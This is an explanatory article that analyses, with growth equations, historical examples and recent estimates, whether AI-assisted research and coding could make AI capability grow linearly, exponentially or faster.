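# Is AI self-improvement exponential? How AI-assisted research and coding affect the growth of AI capability

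## What is the argument that better AI makes AI progress faster?

People improve artificial intelligence by doing research and writing code, and AI systems now do a good part of both. An advance in AI can therefore speed up the work behind the next advance. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement, though some writers use the term for any technology that helps to develop itself and others only for an AI system that can design and build its successor without human help. The loop matters well before AI reaches that point, because even partial help could change how fast AI improves and whether its growth is linear, exponential or faster than exponential.

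Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Progress in AI comes from research and coding.
2. AI systems already do some of that research and coding.
3. A more capable AI system does the work better, faster or more cheaply.
4. So the speed of AI progress depends on the level that AI has already reached.

Few people now dispute that AI systems do some of the work of developing AI. *When AI builds itself*, from the AI company Anthropic, reports that more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026 came from its own model, Claude. People disagree about how much this help speeds up progress, and whether the speed-up leads to further speed-ups.

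### How a model gets better

Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, which learn from data. To improve one, a researcher starts with an idea, such as a change to the network's structure or to the examples it learns from. A person or an AI model writes the code, and the team tests the change on a small network to see whether it learns faster or performs better. Changes that pass this test go into a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the new model's internal settings over weeks or months. Anthropic divides this work into engineering, which covers the code, the infrastructure and the supervision of training, and research, which covers choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next.

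AI helps with these unevenly. A model can write the code for an experiment in a minute instead of a day, but the experiment takes just as long to run because its running time depends on the chips. The process uses three kinds of computing power, or compute: training compute for the final run, experimental compute for testing ideas, and inference compute for running finished models, including those that do research.

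A better model can come from more compute or from better use of the same compute. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gives rough yearly rates for both. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and investment in AI hardware about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade. Over that same decade, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Multiplying the three rates gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to ten. This product is the yearly growth in what is usually called "effective compute". Each year, a developer can do what would have taken ten times its hardware the year before. Algorithms account for about 1.6 of the 3.5 doublings each year, or a little under half. Some estimates put the algorithmic gain at sixfold a year, which would make its share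 more than half.

The split between algorithms and compute matters because AI research assistants can improve algorithms much faster than they can increase compute. A company can use a better algorithm as soon as the code works, but more compute requires chips, factories, electricity and funding. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, therefore treats software, chip design and chip production as separate feedback loops. Most arguments about rapid self-improvement concern the software loop, which can run without new factories.

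### The simplest version in numbers

Let C stand for capability, meaning what an AI system can do, expressed on some numerical scale. The simplest way to make progress depend on the level already reached is to make it proportional:

dC/dt = kC

The left side is how fast capability rises, and k is a constant. If C doubles, so does that speed. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord starts from the same equation and compares it to a population of animals, where twice as many animals have twice as many young. The equation's solution is exponential growth, C(t) = C₀e^(kt), with a doubling time of about 0.69/k. If k is 0.69 per year, capability doubles every year as long as the equation holds.

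Two other patterns are useful for comparison. In one, AI's help does not grow, and capability rises by the same amount each year. In the other, each doubling of capability takes half as long as the one before.

| Years elapsed | Steady additions | Exponential growth | Shortening doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 25 | 28 | 40 |
| 1.75 | 27.5 | 34 | 80 |
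| 2 | 30 | 40 | no finite value |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | – |

All three columns start at 10 and reach 20 after one year, so those two values alone can't distinguish them. By year two, the first column has gone from 10 to 20 to 30, and the second from 10 to 20 to 40. The columns differ in their growth rate, which is the yearly change divided by the level at the start of the year. In the first column, which adds the same amount each year, the growth rate falls from 100% in the first year to 50% in the second. It stays constant in the second column, which shows exponential growth, and rises in the third.

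The last column reaches infinity at year two because each doubling takes half as long as the one before (1 year, then ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on), and these times add up to two years. Shrinking doubling times don't always have this effect. If the doublings took 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼, ⅕ and so on, their sum would grow past any limit, so capability would outgrow every exponential but still be finite at every date. Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite, and Ord treats such a point as a sign that the model must stop fitting before then.

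Some things have grown with ever shorter doubling times. Forethought gives the example of human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million at the start of the common era, 140 years to double from 800 million in 1760, and 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960. More people produced more food and more ideas for producing food. This kind of acceleration ends when some limit slows growth, and a graph of the whole history then looks like an S.

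### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. This is less certain than he claimed, because even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements could be small or take a long time.

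The inventor Ray Kurzweil's version of the argument does not require a superhuman machine to start the loop. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that the methods produced by one stage of technology are used to create the next, as when engineers design computers with the help of computers. His simple model assumes that computing power is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Combining the two gives dC/dt = kC again, so computing power grows exponentially.

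Kurzweil's data, however, showed the growth rate itself rising. By his count, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. To reproduce this acceleration, he added spending on computers to his model and assumed that it grew exponentially on its own. In his model, then, the loop alone produces a constant growth rate, and the growth in spending produces the acceleration. It is similarly unclear how much of any acceleration in AI today comes from the loop, because investment is rising quickly while AI systems take on more of the research.

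Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who helped popularise the term recursive self-improvement, thought that people were seeing strong feedback where there was hardly any. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) he describes a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. The man has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but his cumulative income still grows in a straight line, by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000. Repeated reinvestment makes the growth exponential. If he puts $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, his holding grows as 100,000e^(0.04t) and doubles about every 17 years.

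Yudkowsky tests for the difference by imagining a change in the level of technology and estimating how much the rate of progress would change. If the chip company Intel had to design its next generation of chips on ten-year-old computers, or received computers from ten years in the future, he guessed that the time to double the number of transistors on a chip, then about eighteen months, would change by a month or so either way. That would make the feedback loop real but weak. If the engineers were themselves software running on Intel's chips, however, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. A reader objected that modern chips are too complex to design on old machines, and Yudkowsky answered that Intel could string many old machines together, but neither had figures from Intel. The same test applies directly to AI companies, by asking how much slower a leading laboratory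 would become if it had to work for a year with the models of two years ago.

According to a summary of Yudkowsky's *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), he also expected that a process good at improving other processes would either flatline or take off once applied to itself, and that anything like human-scale progress was very unlikely. The last few years don't fit this prediction well. AI has contributed to its own development for some time now, and progress has been fast but has neither flatlined nor taken off yet.

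The closest philosophical statement of dC/dt = kC came two years later. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument from explicit premises and found that it depends mostly on one, which he called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought this was the most promising premise for an opponent to challenge. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be much better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. In that last case, every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

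Chalmers also showed that the argument works under weaker assumptions. The thesis only has to hold for one type of system over perhaps a hundred steps. The argument also doesn't require a single thing called intelligence. It works for any ability if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems that have it. His example was programming ability. Other abilities, such as scientific ability, would then rise only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability, and how strongly they correlate is a separate question.

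### What to measure

Chalmers also noticed that if the argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, because one can always rescale. This problem affects every claim in this field about exponential growth. If successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on one scale, their intelligence is growing exponentially, but on a scale that takes the base-2 logarithm of those scores, the same machines score 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is linear growth. We therefore can't say whether AI self-improvement is exponential without specifying the scale.

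Current research mainly uses three measures. One is algorithmic efficiency (A), the inverse of the training compute that a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If half the compute suffices, A has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as its example. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train a model to GPT-2's level of performance by a factor of 700, so efficiency doubled roughly every nine months. A is easy to interpret because it is based on a count of computing operations. Its weakness is that it tracks the compute needed to reach an old level of ability, while most people want to know about new ones.

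The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Anthropic has an internal version called AECI. Differences between scores are meaningful, but the zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 160 doesn't mean a model is twice as capable as one that scores 80. ECI scores can rise in a straight line while the underlying capability grows exponentially.

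The time horizon is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. Anthropic cites about four minutes for its best model of March 2024 and twelve hours for its successor two years later. Measured in hours, growth looks exponential. But the definition doesn't establish whether a model with a twelve-hour horizon is twice as useful to researchers as one with a six-hour horizon.

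Cunningham and colleagues call the ECI and the time horizon the common measures of capability and warn that both have flaws. The choice of measure affects the argument's third step. For example, if each additional point on the ECI makes AI researchers a fixed percentage more productive, even a linear rise in the index means exponential growth in productivity.

### The argument in 2026

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in June 2026. Unlike the older texts, it draws on a company's own records, and it directly addresses the objection that AI systems do only the easy part. People at Anthropic still choose which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. If that judgement drives progress, faster coding might not matter much.

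Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from researchers making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that its model Claude is good at this work. Ideas as big as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Even if Claude never develops good judgement, people could spend most of their time setting directions, which is a small fraction of the work, and each person would direct far more work than before. The company concludes that even a conservative reading of its evidence implies "compounding acceleration".

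That conclusion is stronger than the reasoning behind it. A researcher who hands over nine tenths of the work to AI may get several times as much done, but this is a one-time increase in speed. For the gain to compound, each new model must raise the researcher's output again by a similar proportion. If judgement stays with people, better models have less and less left to take over. *When AI builds itself* explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. This has already happened at Anthropic, where the increase in new code made human code review a bottleneck. Anthropic's case for compounding therefore depends on its bolder interpretation, that research judgement is another skill that models lack at first and then learn.

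Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls, either because chips and energy run short or because scaling does not produce judgement. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely. In the second, which it believes is where things are heading, AI does most of the development while people set directions and check results. In the third, AI designs its own successors, and the pace of progress would depend on how much compute is available and how quickly more efficient algorithms are found.

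### Three claims that people run together

Much of the confusion about self-improvement comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for a stronger one. The weakest claim is that AI helps to build AI. This is true, but we can conclude little from it alone. Cunningham and colleagues point out that most technologies arguably have this kind of feedback, and that AI has had it for a long time.

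The claim that the help grows as AI becomes more capable is bolder, and it depends on which capabilities improve. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that recent gains owe a great deal to a training method that rewards answers a computer can check automatically. This method suits code and mathematics well, but not choosing a hypothesis or noticing that a line of research has failed, so AI could improve quickly on coding tests without improving as much at the rest of research. This argument applies Chalmers's point about correlated abilities to current AI. It is a fair objection to measuring progress by coding benchmarks alone, though it gives no reason to think that models will stay poor at the other parts of research.

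The strongest claim is that AI's help with AI research is enough to keep growth exponential or make it even faster. Good inferred this directly from the premise that machines can design machines. Cunningham and colleagues point out that fully automating AI research does not guarantee acceleration, because new ideas may become harder to find as fast as the automated researchers improve. They note that some writers still assume it does. They use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for a growth rate that rises through AI's own contribution, with human labour, compute and other outside inputs held constant.

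An example from Forethought shows how small a difference in output can separate exponential growth from slower growth. A system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of them. It adds 2 units to its 200, a growth rate of 1%. Once its inputs have doubled to 400, its growth rate depends on the new output. If the output is 40, the system adds 4 units and still grows at 1%, which is exponential growth. If the output is 80, the rate rises to 2%. If the output is only 30, the system adds 3 units, more than the 2 it added before, but its growth rate falls to 0.75%.

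## When is growth proportional to capability, and when is it slower or faster?

In Forethought's example, growth stayed exponential when a doubling of inputs brought twice the output and accelerated when it brought four times the output. With only 1.5 times the output, growth would slow down. One equation covers all of these cases:

dA/dt = kA^φ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) is an elasticity, meaning that a 1% rise in A increases that speed by about φ%. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^φ, so φ is 1 if the speed doubles, 2 if it quadruples, and about 0.58 if it rises 1.5-fold.

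*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out the kinds of growth that this equation can produce:

- If φ = 0, the speed of progress doesn't depend on A. Efficiency rises by the same amount each year, which is linear growth.
- If φ = 0.5, A has to quadruple before progress goes twice as fast. Growth is then quadratic, as in the series 1, 4, 9, 16.
- If φ = 1, the speed is proportional to A and growth is exponential.
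- If φ is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed. On paper, A then reaches infinity at a finite date. With φ = 2, a quantity that starts at 1 and is due to reach infinity after one year stands at 2 after six months, 4 after nine months and 10 after about eleven months.

A negative φ is possible too. Each advance then slows the next one even in absolute terms, and growth is slower than linear.

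Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, kA^(φ−1). As A rises, the growth rate falls if φ < 1 and rises if φ > 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before.

### From exponents to months

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a first doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. The table starts from the same figure and varies only φ.

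| | φ = 0 | φ = 0.7 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 2 | 1.23 | 1 | 0.76 |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 9 months | 5.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6 years | 10.3 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Ninth doubling | 96 years | 2 years | 4.5 months | 16 days |
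| All nine doublings | 192 years | 8.9 years | 3.4 years | 1.4 years |

Nine doublings raise efficiency about 500-fold. They take between seventeen months and nearly two centuries, depending on φ, even though efficiency starts growing at the same rate in every column.

The last column shows Chan and colleagues' calculation for a world in which AI does all AI research and nothing else limits it. With φ at 1.39, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 1.31, so the growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months. At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

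All the times in the table are proportional to the length of the first doubling. If efficiency triples each year, as in the more cautious estimates, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the pace reaches tenfold after about 29 months instead of 17.

The same column also gives a reason for caution. If the doubling times kept shrinking at this rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months. The forecast of a tenfold pace therefore falls less than two months before the date at which the equation gives an infinite result. The equation could still be a good guide up to the seventeenth month, but it has to fail very soon afterwards. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that models of this kind break down in the limit, and add that economists have tested them on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in question here.

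The table also holds the starting pace fixed, but automation would probably change it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect that AI systems able to do all the research on AI software would soon supply far more research labour than people do now. Their rough guess is that this might cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two. In the equation, the added labour raises k, and growth after that depends on φ.

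A high k can outweigh a low φ for years. Suppose that φ is 0.7 but the first doubling takes only one month. Each doubling takes longer than the last, yet the first nine take two years in total, compared with 3.4 years for exponential growth at 4.5 months per doubling. Exponential growth catches up around the thirteenth doubling, after almost five years and an 8,000-fold gain. So a large speed-up doesn't require exponential growth, and evidence that AI has made research several times faster would not by itself show whether progress will keep accelerating.

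### Exact proportionality is a boundary case

Growth is exponential only if φ is exactly 1. It slows down if φ is lower and accelerates if φ is higher. Economists call this a knife-edge condition and have argued over it for decades. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) note that several well-known theories of economic growth from the early 1990s rest on such an assumption, though they argue that this family of theories is more general than it looks.

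AI progress can be close to exponential for some years if φ is near 1 but not exactly 1. At φ = 0.95, each doubling takes only 3.5% longer than the last. After ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, the doubling time has risen by 41%. That trend would be hard to tell from an exponential using the data now available on AI, where estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency differ by a factor of two or more. Assuming exponential growth is much riskier when predicting the next thirty doublings.

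Ord also questions whether the knife edge is as thin as it seems. Exact proportionality looks unlikely if the true relationship is a power of A and the power could be any number, but the relationship might take another form. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to log(A), so that adding researchers makes each one slightly more productive. Then dA/dt = kA log(A), and the growth rate rises for ever but A stays finite at every date, much as it did when the doublings took 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year.

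Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. It would never reach infinity at a finite date if that pattern continued, although it may look as if it would. Ord concludes that returns measured over a limited period can't establish whether growth will reach infinity at a finite date.

Capability would also not reach infinity in practice because the equation treats feedback as continuous, whereas an AI company has to finish an improvement before it can use it to make the next one. Take φ = 2 and k = 1, and let A start at 1. In continuous time, A reaches infinity at time 1. If the improvements instead arrive in steps, each adding A² to A, the series runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. A grows explosively but is still finite after any number of steps. It could reach infinity by a fixed date only if the steps became shorter so quickly that infinitely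 many fit into the time available.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could shorten the steps without limit. If they reach some minimum length, and each still improves A by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again, at a faster rate. Ord finds it plausible that exponential growth at human speed will be followed by a period of acceleration while AI shortens the steps, then exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau. The assumption that each step keeps bringing the same percentage gain is weak, because improvements may become harder to find.

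### Where the exponent comes from

So far φ has been just a number. To say what determines it, researchers have borrowed a model from the economics of innovation. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed it to fix a problem in earlier theories, which predicted that economies with more researchers should grow at a faster percentage rate. The record of industrialised countries did not bear this out. In the notation now usual in writing on AI, and leaving out a constant, the corrected equation is:

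dA/dt = R^λ A^(1−β)

R is research effort, which at first meant the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the speed of progress changes when more of them work at the same time. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.7, they make progress only 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of A is R^λ divided by A^β. If β = 0, the same team can improve A by the same percentage every year. If β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the team's percentage gains by 29%, and if β = 1, it cuts them in half.

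If the research staff R is constant, the equation reduces to dA/dt = kA^φ, with φ = 1 − β. Any positive β puts φ below 1, so a fixed team can't sustain exponential growth. It can still make progress, adding the same amount to A every year if β = 1, or producing quadratic growth if β = 0.5. Groth, Koch and Steger (2006), in *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth*, use the Jones model without population growth to argue that economists need a broader concept of regular growth than exponential growth.

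Now let AI do all the research, on a fixed stock of computing power. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much research work, so R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

dA/dt = kA^λ A^(1−β) = kA^(1−β+λ)

With this feedback, the exponent becomes φ = 1 − β + λ. Better AI supplies more research effort, which raises φ by λ, while the remaining ideas get harder to find, which lowers it by β. Growth is exponential if λ = β, slower than exponential if β is larger, and faster if λ is larger. For example, λ = 0.7 and β = 1 give φ = 0.7, the slowing growth in the table's second column. If AI does only part of the research, effort rises less than in proportion to A, and φ is lower.

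Most writers express the balance as a ratio, the returns to research, r = λ/β. Growth is exponential at r = 1, slower below it and faster above it. The ratio has a practical meaning, which Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*: if doubling the inputs to research multiplies the output by 2^r, then the returns are r. For AI, the inputs are all the research effort spent so far and the output is the quality of the software. With r = 2, a doubling of cumulative effort doubles software quality twice. (Ord's paper uses the letter r for the exponent φ, which is a different quantity.)

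An example shows why the threshold is 1. Suppose AI systems have done 100 units of research in total. If r = 1, doing another 100 doubles the quality of the software, which doubles the amount of research the chips can do in a month. Doubling the total again takes 200 units, but the systems now work twice as fast, so they finish in the same time. If r is below 1, their speed less than doubles and each doubling of total research takes longer than the last, while if r is above 1, each takes less time.

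### The ratio does not fix the speed

Whether growth slows or accelerates depends on r, but how sharply it does so also depends on β, because φ = 1 + β(r − 1). If β is close to 1, φ nearly equals r. If β is small, even a high r produces only gentle acceleration.

This affects the calculation by Chan and colleagues, who use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a ratio of 1.39. These values are averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than twice as fast. This is possible, since researchers can learn from one another, but many versions of the model rule it out by limiting λ to 1 or less.

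If we halve both numbers, to λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505, r is still 1.39, but φ drops to about 1.2. Each doubling now takes 87% as long as the last instead of 76%. Starting from the same 4.5 months, growth takes about 32 months to reach a tenfold pace, almost twice as long as before. Historical data are much better for estimating the ratio than the two numbers separately. Over a period of steady growth, we can measure how many times software doubled for each doubling of effort, but many pairs of λ and β fit that measurement equally well. The date of the tenfold pace is therefore less certain than whether growth speeds up or slows down, which is also far from settled.

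Chan and colleagues offer two ways to justify the step from A to R. If progress reduces the compute needed to run finished models, the same chips can run more copies, and research effort plausibly rises in proportion. If progress instead reduces the compute needed to train models, a company gets better models rather than more copies. The calculation then requires the effective number of researchers to rise in proportion to these gains, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

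Ord argues that the equation therefore models an explosion of labour but not an explosion of intelligence. This could make the forecast too low, because a company could spend its efficiency gains on smarter researchers instead of more of them, and presumably would when that was the better choice. Chan and colleagues similarly note that a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. For the same reason, the forecast could also be too high if the efficiency gains mostly produce more copies of a system that isn't good enough to find the next important idea.

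λ and β may also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the software that suit it and then is left with the parts that don't. For example, if a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, that use can at most double. Growth could meet the condition for acceleration during a spurt and fail it a few months later. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually fall below 1 because computing has physical limits.

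### Exponential growth without any feedback

A quantity can also grow exponentially because people put more and more effort into increasing it. In the Jones model, the growth rate of A is R^λ divided by A^β. Suppose that human researchers and their computing power grow at a steady rate n, with no contribution from AI. The top of the fraction then grows at the rate λn, and the bottom grows at β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate of A stays constant when the two match:

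growth rate of A = λn/β = rn

A eventually grows exponentially for any positive λ and β, as long as the inputs keep growing exponentially. If A grows faster than rn, ideas get harder to find faster than effort increases, so growth slows down. If A grows more slowly than rn, the opposite happens and growth speeds up.

Computer chips are the standard example. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) describes how the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. By the end of that period, each doubling took 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s. If ideas had not become harder to find, the extra research should have raised the growth rate 18-fold.

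Jones estimates that β was about 0.2 for chips, assuming that λ = 1, which puts φ at 0.8. If the industry had kept its research staff at the 1971 level, each doubling would have taken 15% longer than the last, and the twenty doublings that it achieved in about forty years would have taken about two hundred. Computers did help engineers design chips throughout this period, so some feedback existed, but the growth in research effort was enough to account for the exponential.

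This explanation arguably leaves the problem unsolved, because it replaces an unexplained exponential in A with another in R. Jones has a good answer for the economy as a whole, where the number of researchers ultimately depends on population, and people, like bacteria, reproduce in proportion to their number. That answer doesn't work for AI. Research teams and chip purchases have grown because investors expected a return, and there is no biological reason for spending to keep growing by a constant percentage.

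AI's inputs have grown fast enough to produce exponential growth. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research staff, experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency have each tripled every year. The same growth could occur without any AI assistance if r were 1, and a different r could produce a different steady rate. The exponential trend in algorithmic efficiency therefore isn't evidence that AI is improving itself.

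*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model with delayed feedback to argue more generally that rapid growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the feedback sustains itself. A company can get rapid growth by spending more, and feedback can be strong while growth is still modest.

A better test is what would happen if the inputs stopped growing, since growth with and without feedback could look identical on a graph while spending is still rising. Take λ = β = 1. Without feedback, a constant research effort makes φ equal to 0, and the exponential trend becomes linear. If AI does all the research, φ equals 1, and growth stays exponential on the same chips.

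In practice, feedback and growing inputs would probably operate together. Suppose that AI does all the research and the compute available to it grows at the rate n. Effort then grows because there are more chips and also because each chip does more. If r is below 1, the growth rate of A settles at:

growth rate of A = rn/(1 − r)

Without feedback, the growth rate would have been rn, so feedback multiplies it by 1/(1 − r). This makes growth twice as fast when r = 0.5 and five times as fast when r = 0.8. If r is 1 or more, the growth rate keeps rising without levelling off for as long as compute grows.

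This is probably the most natural way for AI self-improvement to be exponential. It requires only that compute keeps growing and that feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration alone, so λ and β don't have to balance exactly. It would be easy to misread, because while AI takes over the research, the growth rate would rise to its new level, and AI really would be accelerating growth for months or years. That acceleration would end by itself, and growth would slow if compute stopped growing.

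### What depends on the scale

Chalmers's point about rescaling applies to A too, but some changes of scale don't affect whether growth is exponential. Suppose one laboratory reports A and another reports A². If A doubles every year, A² quadruples every year, so the second laboratory reports a higher growth rate, but both report exponential growth. The same is true of any positive power of A.

Growth that isn't exponential changes shape when capability is measured on a different scale. If A rises in a straight line, for example, A² follows a quadratic curve. On a scale A^m, with m > 0, the exponent φ becomes 1 + (φ − 1)/m. This stays on the same side of 1 as φ, so changing the scale can't turn slower-than-exponential growth into faster-than-exponential growth.

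A logarithmic scale can make exponential growth look linear. Ord uses chess programs to show how this causes confusion. Players receive Elo ratings, which are essentially logarithms of the odds of winning. Programs have gained rating points at a roughly steady rate, so people say that computer chess improves linearly. But equal gains in rating multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by equal factors, so one could just as well describe the same progress as exponential.

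The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raises the same issue. When Cunningham and colleagues needed a measure of capability for their equations, they used the exponential of the index, exp(ECI), instead of the index itself. Across the models in Epoch's data, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points whenever the logarithm of training compute rises by 1, which works out at 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Combining the two figures gives these patterns:

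| Measure | Change in one year | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 10 times as much | exponential |
| ECI | 15 points more | linear |
| exp(ECI) | about 3 million times as much | exponential |

All three rows describe the same models. The factor of three million doesn't mean that anything has become three million times better. Linear growth in the ECI isn't necessarily slow progress, since it could transform the economy if fifteen points separate a model that completes an hour's work from one that completes a week's. Genewein and colleagues therefore leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute will bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or something in between.

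Whether growth reaches infinity can depend on the scale. Ord compares two measures of a system's reliability, the share of tasks it gets right and its average time between mistakes. If the system improves from 99% to 99.9% to 100%, the first measure rises only slightly, while the second grows tenfold and then becomes infinite. METR's time horizon is somewhat like the second measure. An infinite time horizon would mean that a system never fails at the kinds of task in METR's tests, but the system might still be poor at work that the tests leave out.

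The scale matters less for the feedback itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that data can determine exponents such as β only up to a common scale, but the ratio that determines whether growth slows or accelerates has a definite value. If we measure software by A² again, each doubling of cumulative research appears to bring twice as many doublings of software quality as before. But a doubling of A² is only a 41% rise in A, so it brings only 41% more research effort. The two changes cancel, and the condition for acceleration stays the same.

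Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as exp(ECI) in their equations, and the same cancellation makes that choice harmless. On that scale, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%. A different scale would change that number, but it would also change how much research effort each 1% of capability adds, so the product of the two would stay the same. That product is the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithmic efficiency improves by 1%, and it can be compared between companies even if they measure capability differently.

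## How quickly do improvements to AI get harder to find?

AI researchers can make some improvements only once. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. After these gains, the next improvement usually takes more work. Once AI does all the research, better software also increases research effort, but progress accelerates only if the returns to research, r, are above 1.

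Nobody can measure r directly, so researchers infer it from how fast software has improved and how fast the effort behind it has grown. They disagree about both rates.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

In the Jones model, if research effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at r times that rate. Rearranging this gives the usual estimate:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

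*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. From 2012 to 2022, the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every 9 months, while the number of people publishing on the subject doubled about every 13 months. Efficiency therefore doubled 13/9 times for each doubling of effort, which puts r at about 1.45. When growth is given in yearly multiples, r is the ratio of their logarithms. For example, if efficiency grows tenfold a year and effort threefold, r is ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1.

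The formula is valid only while growth is steady. For example, if a team's size stays constant and λ = β = 1, the true r is 1 and the team adds the same amount to efficiency every year. But efficiency is growing and effort is not, so dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives infinity.

Stockfish, an open-source chess program that contributors have updated frequently since 2013, provides a real example. Erdil and colleagues converted its gains in playing strength into gains in efficiency, counting about 100 rating points as a doubling. They measured effort by the number of tests the project ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the two gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted a statistical model to 255 measurements over time, they got an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

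If 0.83 is right, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, helped by a jump in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network. Simple division treats such a period as evidence of high returns, even if it can't last. (The fitted value isn't significantly below 1 either, so the chess data don't settle which side of the threshold r is on.)

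Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress has been smooth enough for the division to be a reasonable benchmark, but they don't expect this to hold if self-improvement changes the growth rate. Effort may already have stopped growing steadily. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The cleanest data on r therefore come from the years before AI did much of the research.

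### Evidence from the wider economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared progress with research effort across the American economy and in particular industries. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, maintaining the same rate of progress in computer hardware, farming and drug development took substantially more research labour over time.

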